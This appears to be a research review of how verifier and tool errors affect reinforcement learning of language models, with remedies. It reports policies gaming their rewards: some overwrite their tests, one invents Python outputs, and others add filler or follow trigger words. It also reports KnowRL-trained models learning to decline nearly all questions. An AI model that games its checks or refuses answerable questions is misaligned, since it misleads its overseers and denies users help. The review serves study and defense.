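Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training takes about twice as many steps when the gap between the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers is 0.5. This ignores changes in σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, which can make the delay much longer. By their equation, a verifier that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones has a gap of 0.9, but it cuts the speed of learning by more than two thirds once the policy is right 99% of the time.

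The result also depends on how developers train the policy. Many add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the effects of the penalty and the reward balance. Noise narrows the gap, which weakens the effect of the reward, so p settles closer to its starting value and more training doesn't help.

To test the analysis, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty. The software tested eight answers per problem and flipped each result at random, independently of the others. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, using the correct rewards.

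| Gap | False accepts | False rejects | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Training helped at every positive gap, did almost nothing at zero and ruined the policy at −0.1, which matches the threshold predicted by the analysis. Rad and colleagues suggest a reason for such a steep collapse at a small negative gap. A policy that gets worse may write longer answers, and the software gives a 0 to any answer that exceeds the length limit. This adds false rejects and lowers the gap further.

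The experiment is much weaker evidence about the accuracy that noisy runs would eventually reach. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, when every noisy run was still behind the clean one. The noisy runs might have caught up later or levelled off at a lower accuracy, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about which.

### Flipping whole groups

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained for much longer on easier problems. Their main dataset, MBPP, contains short Python exercises with three unit tests each. They trained on 374 problems and measured progress on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests that an answer passed, or −0.25 if the answer had no code block. They never corrupted the −0.25 penalty, which matters for the results at high noise.

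In the main experiment, each group of 16 answers had a fixed chance of having all its test results reversed, with passes counted as failures and failures as passes. The software made a new random draw each time a problem came up. The table gives Qwen3 8B's scores, averaged over three to six runs per setting. The model started at 0.487.

| Groups flipped | Gap | Best score | Average of two late checks |
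|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 0.355 |

With up to 20% random verdict error, scores late in training were within one point (0.01) of those from the clean runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss somewhat larger than one point is possible. These intervals cover only differences between runs on the same 90 problems, and a new set of problems would add more uncertainty.

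At a gap of 0.4, Plesner and colleagues' policy kept about 95% of the improvement it made with clean rewards. Rad and colleagues' policy kept between 22% and 40% at a gap of 0.3. Training time probably explains part of the difference. At 48 problems per step, Plesner and colleagues' runs went through their training set about 33 times, so a problem with a flipped reward on one pass usually had a correct one on the next. This fits the claim that noise mostly slows learning.

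It also matters whether rewards flip together or independently. If all 16 rewards in a group flip together, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. At a 10% flip rate, nine groups in ten are correct and the tenth is exactly reversed, so the average update still points in the right direction. If each answer's reward flips independently at the same rate, only about 19% of groups have no errors, and each error also changes the advantages of the other answers in its group.

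Plesner and colleagues compared these types at 10% noise. Flipping individual answers or individual test results lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points in Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, while flipping whole groups lowered it by less than one point. Most of these comparisons used one or two runs, but they suggest that even with purely random errors, the gap alone doesn't determine how well training works.

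The measured effect of noise also depends on how many attempts the policy gets. At 40% noise, the policy solved 75.6% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 81.4% after clean training. With 16 attempts, it solved 89.4% in both cases. The noise made the policy less reliable without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

A smaller test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B started at 0.540 and reached 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% of groups flipped and 0.603 with 30%. Each score is the best from a single run, and the test used a different training algorithm, so the results add only modest support.

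### How a zero gap reached 0.781

Plesner and colleagues also varied false accepts and false rejects separately. The grid gives the best score that Qwen3 8B reached in each setting.

| False rejects | 5% false accepts | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
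| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The bottom-right figure is hard to reconcile with the gap analysis. When both error rates are 50%, the gap is zero, so the policy should learn nothing about programming from the test results, but its score rose from 0.487 to 0.781.

The most likely explanation is the format penalty. Early in training, many answers ran out of space before they were finished, and an answer without a code block gets −0.25 however noisy the test results are. The policy could therefore learn to finish its answers and include the code. For example, suppose 30% of answers had no code block and the rest averaged 0.80. The overall average would be 0.485. If the policy learned to always include its code, the average would rise to 0.80 without the policy getting any better at programming. Plesner and colleagues don't have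 the records to separate this kind of improvement from better programming.

The way the noise was injected also helps. For each group, the software makes two random draws, one for false rejects and one for false accepts. If neither error is drawn, the rewards stay as they are, and if both are drawn, all the rewards flip. If only one is drawn, every answer with a code block gets the same score. When both error rates are 50%, this happens in half of the groups. The model can learn only formatting from those groups, because their rewards differ only between answers with code and answers without it.

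The 0.781 is also a best score, which hides any later decline, and every setting in the grid used a single random seed. In the main experiment, where the gap at 50% noise was also zero, four seeds averaged a best score of 0.599 and a late score of 0.355, which is below the starting score. Results also varied widely between runs. The 0.781 is therefore not evidence that training tolerates useless verdicts.

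### Are false accepts worse than false rejects?

The grid does not consistently show whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm. With 50% false rejects and 5% false accepts, the policy reached 0.896, and with the rates swapped it reached 0.878, so false accepts look worse. But the order reverses at 50% and 15%, where the policy reached 0.860 with more false rejects and 0.886 with more false accepts.

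Plesner and colleagues show that neither comparison is meaningful. When only one of the two draws comes up, the answers all get 0 or all get 1, and subtracting the mean leaves 0 either way. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages practically unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite the work as advice to prioritize precision, or avoiding false accepts, but the revised analysis doesn't support it.

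Rad and colleagues' experiment is a fairer test because it flipped each answer separately. At a gap of 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% with only false rejects and 14.6% with only false accepts. They link this difference to the speed of learning in the long run, but in their equation errors eventually disappear faster when there are no false rejects, which would favour the run with only false accepts.

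The policy's low starting accuracy is a better explanation, since it solved only about 12.8% of the problems before training. With 70% false rejects and no false accepts, every answer that gets a 1 is right. With 70% false accepts and no false rejects, 83% of the answers that get a 1 are wrong, because the policy gives so many wrong answers.

For a question that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, with answers sampled in groups of eight, the calculated average advantage of a right answer is 2.26 higher than that of a wrong answer when rewards are clean. The difference falls to 0.75 with only false rejects and 0.60 with only false accepts. False rejects leave 73% of groups with no rewarded answers, and those groups don't change the policy. With false accepts, 91% of groups produce an update, but most of the reward differences within them come from wrong verdicts.

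By the same calculation, false rejects do more damage than false accepts when a policy is right 87.2% of the time, because most of its answers are then correct and can be falsely rejected. If errors are random and the gap is equal, the more damaging error therefore changes from false accepts to false rejects as questions get easier.

### Where the tolerance runs out

Other models and training methods have tolerated errors less well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, although the gap between the reward rates for correct and wrong answers was still 0.4.

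In another study they review, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty but left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so its absence explains part of the loss. The KL penalty could explain some of the rest, as Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts.

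The choice of model can also make training look more robust to verdict errors than it is. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some attribute the gains to clipping or to the strength of the model.

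This matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy use a Qwen model. Rad and colleagues' programming problems seem to be a sounder test, though, because their Qwen model gained only 0.6 points at a zero gap.

Errors from a real judge can do more harm than injected noise. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted, without running the code, whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, well below the runs with 30% of groups flipped. The small judge's rewards kept rising while the policy's real score fell. One run per judge isn't enough to show which errors caused this, but random flips wouldn't be expected to produce that pattern.

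### Which tool errors are random?

The gap analysis assumes that the chance of a verdict error depends only on whether the answer is right. Under this assumption, all right answers to a question are equally likely to be wrongly rejected, whatever their wording, length or subject.

Random network failures fit this assumption well because they are equally likely whatever claim the query contains. An overloaded sandbox fits if it fails at random, but not if it mostly times out on slow programs, because correct but slow solutions are then wrongly rejected more often than correct, fast ones. An outage that affects a whole group fits less well but may do little harm, since such a group provides no training signal.

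Gaps in web coverage cause more false rejects for obscure subjects than for well-known ones, and they usually persist when the search is repeated, so these errors aren't random. Plesner and colleagues' experiments drew new errors on every pass, which tended to cancel out, and they say their noise doesn't model persistent blind spots. Their results therefore may not apply to coverage gaps, to a parser that always rejects fractions, or to a judge that repeatedly misreads the same kind of task.

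An average gap can hide such errors. Suppose a checker has a gap of 0.9 on 95% of questions, but on the other 5% it finds a stale page, accepts the outdated answer and rejects the current one. The gap on those questions is −1. The average is still about 0.8, which looks safe, but training teaches the policy the outdated answers to those questions.

The rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a verifier that had no reference answers. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%. That leaves a false-accept rate of 83%, so a false-reject rate above 17% would make the gap negative. The test took place outside reinforcement learning, but it suggests a gap measured before training may not last.

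Cai and colleagues tested what happens when the false-reject rate depends on an answer's format. Their checker accepted 20% of wrong answers whatever the format, but it rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% in others, such as decimals. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was therefore 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for the others, both well above zero. Even so, training on these rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

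Their mathematics shows that when errors depend on features of the answer, the expected update contains a term that the simple gap leaves out, the covariance between the errors and the direction in which each answer pushes the policy. If a checker often rejects decimals, this term pushes the policy away from decimals whether or not they are correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a controlled study of systematic errors, likewise concludes that neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index reliably predicts how training turns out.

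## Can a model in training profit from systematic tool errors?

If a checker often rejects decimals, the policy learns to avoid them, even when they are correct. The policy can also learn to give one kind of wrong answer more often if the checker often accepts it. Researchers have produced this effect by planting errors in a simple checker, and it has also appeared with language models used as judges. No published experiment appears to show it with a reward based on web search.

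### Selection without any knowledge of the tool

The policy doesn't have to know which tools the reward model uses or where they fail. Its answers vary, some of them happen to trigger an error in their favour, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this for a checker that never rejects a right answer. Training then maximises the probability of acceptance, which under this assumption is a sum:

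probability of acceptance = probability of a right answer + probability of an accepted wrong answer

The policy can raise the total through either term. The paper calls every accepted wrong answer a hack, so the word does not imply that the policy intended it.

A made-up case shows how far this can go. Suppose the policy makes two kinds of claim. Ordinary claims are true 80% of the time, and the checker labels 95% of them correctly. The other kind repeats what many web pages say on subjects where those pages are often wrong, such as who first said a famous line. Only 30% of these claims are true, but the checker accepts 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. The acceptance rates are

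ordinary claims: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

web-error claims: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.915

The web-error claims are much less accurate, but they earn more reward, so training makes them more common.

| Share of web-error claims | Measured accuracy | True accuracy | Checker's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 92% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 65% |
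| 80% | 0.89 | 0.40 | 47% |

At the start, the checker's measured and true accuracy are both 92%. Although the checker does not change, by the end it is wrong more often than right, because the policy has moved towards the claims that the checker gets wrong. The reward gap would not reveal the problem. It stays positive throughout because the checker accepts true claims slightly more often than false ones, even among the web-error claims.

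Even a very crude training method would have this effect. Suppose the developers keep only the accepted claims, train the policy to reproduce their mix, and repeat. The share of web-error claims rises from 5% to only 5.9% in the first round, but it reaches 80% after about 25 rounds. Repeated training compounds the kind of mistake the checker made in the A and B calculation, where it ranked one pair of answers wrongly.

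The result depends on how often the checker accepts false web-error claims. If it accepted 60% of them, web-error claims as a whole would pass 70.5% of the time, less often than ordinary claims, and training would make them rarer. The break-even acceptance rate is about 69%.

Some features of real training also slow the drift. Group-relative training can reinforce web-error claims only on prompts where some answers contain more of them than others. It also scores whole answers. If an answer has 30 claims and its score is the share that are supported, swapping one ordinary claim for a web-error claim raises the expected score by about 0.005, while chance alone moves the score by about 0.08. The policy would need many samples to learn a single false fact this way. A habit that affects many claims at once, such as always giving the best-known version of a story, would be easier to reinforce.

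Language models learn from web text, so a model in training probably already makes the errors that many web pages repeat. Someone could also create such an error on purpose by publishing pages for the checker to find.

### Wrong observations and badly specified rewards

People use the term "reward hacking" for two problems that need different fixes. In one, the tool returns something false or the reward model misreads the tool's output, so a wrong answer is rewarded as correct. In the other, every observation is correct, but the reward formula gives points for something its designers didn't want, such as true statements that don't answer the question.

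If a perfect tool would eliminate the undeserved points, the policy was profiting from a tool error. If the points would remain, the reward formula is at fault and a better search engine won't help. Most of the published evidence on factuality rewards concerns the formula.

### Loopholes in a factuality reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a live reward while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. (Their method is the one that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.) VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, and they cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. With S supported claims out of T, the reward is

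reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

or −1 if the answer breaks the required format. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two.

The added 1 in the first term avoids division by zero. It also stops an answer with one safe fact from getting full marks, as it would under plain precision. That answer gets 0.5, while an answer with 30 supported claims out of 30 gets 0.97.

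This leaves another loophole. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Suppose an answer makes 10 claims about the man and the checker supports 5, which gives a first term of 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45. Adding 20 true statements about immigration law raises it to 25 ÷ 31 = 0.81. With μ at 0.1, the weight in the paper's main model, losing the relevance comparison forfeits only 0.1, so the padding still increases the total reward. A perfect search engine would also support all 20 statements, so the problem comes from the reward formula rather than from search errors.

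Chen and colleagues trained models with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. They measured the win rate by having GPT-4o compare each model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
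| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The relevance term largely fixed this, but weighting detail more heavily brought the problem back.

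The drop from 43.5% to 36.9% is oddly large, though, because at a weight of 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the detail term. Such a small incentive might add up over training, but some of the drop could be chance variation between runs.

These experiments can't show whether the policy also learned to gain reward from false search results. For the final scores, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore, which runs on different language models from the training version but also gets its evidence from Google Search. If the policy had learned to repeat errors that Google results support, both versions would have counted those errors as correct. Chen and colleagues didn't have people check the claims because they considered it too expensive, and they acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. Some of the 23-point gain in precision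 could therefore come from web errors, but the published scores don't show how much.

### How much filler does the reward cause?

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that have support but don't address the prompt. When they reproduced the method, 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, for example, the model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous designers. This response scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. A plain "I don't know" would have scored 0 on that term because it makes no claims.

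The average reward also rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, so the model had an incentive to add them. But the 36% doesn't show that training on this reward caused the filler, because every method in the comparison that produced long answers also produced filler, in 36% to 46% of biographies.

The reproduction also ran for only 400 steps, about 11% of the published training. The average reward barely moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the policy hadn't learned to exploit much. The Suarez answer comes from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but that term could have changed the reward by at most 0.1.

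The amount of filler is also uncertain. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed only 55% of the claims it had marked irrelevant. Removing the marked claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions, and both ranges are upper bounds.

Chen and colleagues' ablation is better evidence that the reward itself changes behaviour, because the win rate changed when the formula did. The reproduction mainly shows that the checker gives credit for filler whenever a model writes it.

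KnowRL has a different loophole, which a policy can exploit even when its observations are accurate. It gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the policy has a probability p of being right, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the policy ended up declining 97% to 100% of the time. A fifth run, which followed the published recipe more closely, kept refusals near 0.2%, so the incentive doesn't always lead the policy to decline.

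However, the released KnowRL model declines to answer very often. On 500 short factual questions, it declined 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Amatya and colleagues still measured a rise in accuracy, from 2.00% to 5.71%, because KnowRL's scoring excludes declined questions.

### Tool-call hacking

A policy that calls tools itself can also game the reward for using them. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies search agents, which are usually rewarded with a weighted sum of two scores, one for following the tool-call format and one for the correctness of the final answer. Neither score depends on whether the agent used what the tools returned. The paper defines tool-call hacking as earning a high reward from these scores with reasoning that doesn't causally depend on the tools' output.

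Part of their evidence is a collapse in the variety of tool calls. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, and 94.6% of its calls then went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which reads the pages a search finds. This is weak evidence by itself, because an agent can rely on one tool and still read its results. The retrained agent also answered about as well as the original, scoring 61.7% against the original's 64.3% on one set of multi-step questions and 67.4% against 66.6% on another.

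In a second test, which addresses the definition more directly, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and left its structure intact. DeepResearcher often continued as if the response contained the information it had searched for. They print one example, which they describe as typical, but don't report how often this happened.

In this case, the policy made the wasted calls itself, and the reward compared its final answer with a known correct one, so no tool error entered the reward. The loophole would exist even with perfect tools, so tool-call hacking is an example of a badly specified reward.

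It could still affect reward models trained by reinforcement learning, such as TIR-Judge. A judge that ran a trivial line of code, ignored the result and gave the right verdict could earn TIR-Judge's full reward. Whether any judge has learned to do this is unknown.

The remedy in *Proof-of-Use* teaches the agent to respond to evidence, but it may also make the agent easier to mislead. When the agent calls a set of results unhelpful, the training software replaces one document with a relevant-sounding passage that a language model wrote and that may be false. It then rewards the agent for becoming more confident that the results are helpful.

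### Have policies learned to profit from false observations?

No published study appears to show a model in training profiting from systematic errors in a reward that searches the web. None of the 16 studies in Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes used a search-based checker. Their literature search ran to September 2026 and could have missed some work.

There also seems to be no experiment in which a policy drifted towards claims that a checker can't refute. Whether such a drift is likely depends on how the checker treats missing evidence. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported unless the search confirms it, so it pushes the policy towards well-documented facts, such as filler about immigration law. A checker that penalised only contradicted claims would instead push the policy towards claims that are hard to refute. It would penalise almost no claims, because contradicted ones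 were rare in Song and colleagues' sample, and a policy could avoid the remaining penalties by replacing checkable details with vague or obscure ones.

The closest natural example of tests passing wrong code comes from a study by Zhang, which Gupta and Joshi review. The study used the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. These tests accepted some of the untrained model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. During training, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The model received undeserved reward without losing real ability, but this doesn't show that it learned to seek wrong passes.

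Two other studies in the review gave the policy access to the program that scored it. In the first, two of eight policies trained only by reinforcement learning learned to overwrite the tests. In the second, the policy cheated 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the problems. A policy that cheats this way does profit from a false observation, but it creates the falsehood itself, whereas the faults in the rest of this section would exist without the policy.

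### Planted errors

The clearest demonstration uses deliberately added errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker had the right answers, but in some runs it also accepted any answer that contained a certain word.

When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open its answers with it and otherwise kept reasoning normally. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy improved but then levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy wrote a short Python program followed by an invented output, and gave that as the answer. In one example, it gave the program's output as about −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

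Even a very low initial rate of false accepts could lead to complete collapse, because the rate rises once the policy finds the trigger. How far accuracy dropped depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

The type of near miss that the checker accepted also mattered. When it accepted answers close to the correct value on either side, training levelled off. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every answer, which left little to learn from. When the accepted errors were lopsided around the correct value, training could collapse even though the checker made fewer mistakes overall. This is probably because lopsided errors reward the policy for moving away from the correct value, while errors on both sides largely cancel out.

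Systematic false rejects did much less harm in these experiments. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, the policy stopped using that format and still reached a similar final accuracy. A policy can usually avoid a false reject by rewording its answer, if another accepted wording exists. Rewording doesn't help with true claims about a poorly documented person, so the result may not apply to gaps in web coverage.

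### Errors that nobody planted

Language-model judges without tools also make systematic errors in how they evaluate answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one such judge that tended to approve answers with a generic opening. After a policy was trained against it, 94.26% of the policy's outputs read "Thought Process:". With another such judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

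*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how such errors accumulate. A judge scored answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger judges checked its decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, about 39% of the newly credited criteria were credited wrongly at first, and this share rose by about 25 points over training. The panel's rating of the policy's quality peaked at step 200. This resembles the made-up case at the start of this section, where a fixed checker becomes less accurate as the policy's answers change. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

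### A stale checker that did no measurable harm

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a stale tool. They trained models with about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so software could work out exactly which features had decided each case. The training scores came from flawed checkers, while an exact checker also scored every answer.

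One flawed checker was out of date by a single rule, and it decided wrongly in 2.3% to 10.1% of cases, depending on which rule was missing. Training with this kind of checker did no measurable harm. Two models trained this way finished with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for two trained with the exact checker.

Another checker did damage without any false information. As with the filler about immigration law, the fault was in what the reward counted. The checker gave credit for citing enough features to settle the decision but took nothing off for extra ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features where three were enough. The flawed score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The damage recurred in all ten runs on a second software setup, but it was much smaller there and statistically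 clear in only seven.

Arunkumar and colleagues explain the difference by how well each checker ranked explanations. In tests before training, the checker with a missing rule ranked the worse of two explanations higher in only 2% to 4% of pairs, while the one that ignored padding did so in 21%. Scores that are too high don't necessarily cause harm. In a single run, training with a language-model judge that initially gave scores that were too high ended with a true score of 0.865, level with the exact checker, because the judge still ranked explanations well.

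A stale web page can fail this ranking test completely on the questions it covers, because it places every outdated answer above every current one.

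## How can tool errors be kept out of the reward?

Developers can intervene at several points to keep a stale page from causing an outdated answer to be rewarded. The reward model can skip the search, the software can check the page's date, a second checker can review the verdict, and an audit during training can show that the policy has drifted. Most experiments on these remedies used agents or simple checkers instead of reward models with tools, and each remedy misses some kinds of error.

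### Using a tool only where it helps

A tool's errors can't affect a verdict if the reward model never calls the tool. For this reason, Findeis and colleagues' system can fall back on an ordinary judge without tools. If a tool looks useful for only one of the two answers being compared, the system decides at random whether to use it.

They tested this on chat and safety questions, which their tools weren't meant for. The system fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of these items, and agreement with the known correct choices dropped by less than 2 points. The whole drop must come from the other 26.1%, so agreement on those items may have dropped by as much as 7 points.

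The filter gives much less protection on questions that need a tool. On the long factual answers with planted errors, the system fell back on only 2.2% of items. The judge with the long, careful prompt gained only 2 points from searching on nearly every item, which took a lot of computing and left it fully exposed to bad search results.

Findeis and colleagues also read 30 of the chat and safety items on which the system used a tool and chose the wrong answer. In 9, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, when the right choice was to refuse a dangerous request, the system sometimes fact-checked both answers and preferred the one with more correct facts. In 18 items, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. Six items fall into both groups, which leaves 9 with other causes. Findeis and colleagues advise developers to let a tool run only on a narrow range of tasks where it clearly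 helps.

### Telling a failed call from a negative finding

After each tool call, the software should record whether the tool found evidence against the answer, found nothing, or failed to run. If it records a 0 in all three cases, every outage lowers the score of answers that may be right.

Some coding systems already leave out answers that a server fault prevented them from scoring, but *Explore More, Drift Less* points out that the order of the steps matters. The software has to remove the failed answer before it computes the group's mean and standard deviation, or the false 0 will still distort the other advantages. In the earlier time-out example, removing it afterwards would give the other right answers +1.29 instead of +1.15. *iCoder-27B* also makes no update from a group with fewer than two scored answers.

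The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a single sandbox misalignment that left the observations of about 40 later steps empty and corrupted the reward for the whole attempt. The developers report an error rate below 1% after repairs, though this figure may not measure the same thing as the 16% in their first audit.

The remedy fails if the software attributes a fault to the wrong source. *Explore More, Drift Less* calls its fault attribution a heuristic and offers no exact method for an agent that can run arbitrary code. The remedy also misses silent errors, because a plausible but wrong value doesn't trigger a fault report.

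### Checking the output again

Tool-using models are particularly vulnerable to plausible but wrong tool outputs. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), seven models succeeded on 97.9% of tasks under clean conditions, but on 45.5% when the benchmark corrupted the tools' outputs or removed parts of them.

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested whether making a model check its work before its answer counted would prevent errors. They gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and secretly replaced at most one tool result per attempt. For example, a tool solving x² − 11x + 24 = 0 returned the root 8 but not 3. Without a check, these faults cut accuracy from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Sonnet 5. With a compulsory check, both models got every scored problem right.

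An optional check helped much less. When the models could ask a fresh copy of themselves to review a result, their accuracy was only 79.3% and 80.0%. They asked for a review in 7 of 54 trials, and all 7 ended with the right answer. Counting other checks, such as redoing the calculation, they checked in 68.5% of trials and were right in all of them. In the rest, they were right only 35.3% of the time. Models may check mostly when an error is easy to spot, so these figures could overstate how much checking helps.

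The mandatory check added a pass and led each model to treat a correct output as suspect in 1 of 31 clean trials, but it did not lower final accuracy. However, the problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and each fault occurred only once. In 11 of 55 trials, the model repeated the call and received the correct value. Retrying works against a random fault like this, but a search engine that returns a stale page will probably return it again.

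In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested persistent faults. In their search test, they chose one false answer for each question and wrote it into the search results for every query the model made. Across 14 models, the false answer ended up in the final answer 68.0% of the time, which they call the adoption rate. When they altered the output of a code tool instead, the rate was 35.5%.

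They then told six of the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls. This lowered the average adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, and accuracy with correct outputs hardly changed. Telling the models to compare search results with their existing knowledge lowered adoption further, to 67.6%, but also cut accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

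The persistence of the faults probably explains much of the difference from the mathematics experiment, but Yang and colleagues also relied on an instruction, whereas the mathematics experiment forced a second pass. A judge could also be forced to make a second pass, and the evidence favours this over letting the judge decide whether to make one.

### Independent sources and dates

To catch a persistent fault, a second check must use a source that doesn't share it. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a fact-checker that searches the web, with a reward meant to prevent premature verdicts. The reward sets a minimum of three valid searches or page visits and gradually reduces the credit for redundant ones. But three calls can return three copies of the same page, so the software would also have to group pages that share an origin.

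Checking dates takes less work. If the parser keeps the date on each record, the software can compare it with the date in the question, although an old claim republished under a new date would still pass. None of the experiments described here measures how date checks affect a reward, so the case for them rests on examples such as the wrong-day weather record.

### Warning labels and training on false outputs

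Another approach is to leave the false output in place and help the model give it less weight. Li and colleagues tried this by adding noise to Themis's training data, and Yang and colleagues tested two other ways with agents.

First, the researchers attached reliability labels to the false search results and told the models to consider them. A "Low" label reduced adoption of the false results from 75.4% to 70.3%, while with a "High" label it was 74.9%. Numerical labels made even less difference. Adoption was 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. A model that properly discounted unreliable tools should show a gap much larger than two points, even though it may reasonably follow a poor source when it knows nothing about the question.

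Second, they trained three open models on both correct and false search results. Group-relative training, which rewarded right answers in both cases, lowered adoption of false results by 2.5 points in one model and raised it by 2.5 and 0.9 points in the others. Training on pairs of responses, where the preferred response resisted the false result, lowered adoption in all three models, but by 4.7 points at most.

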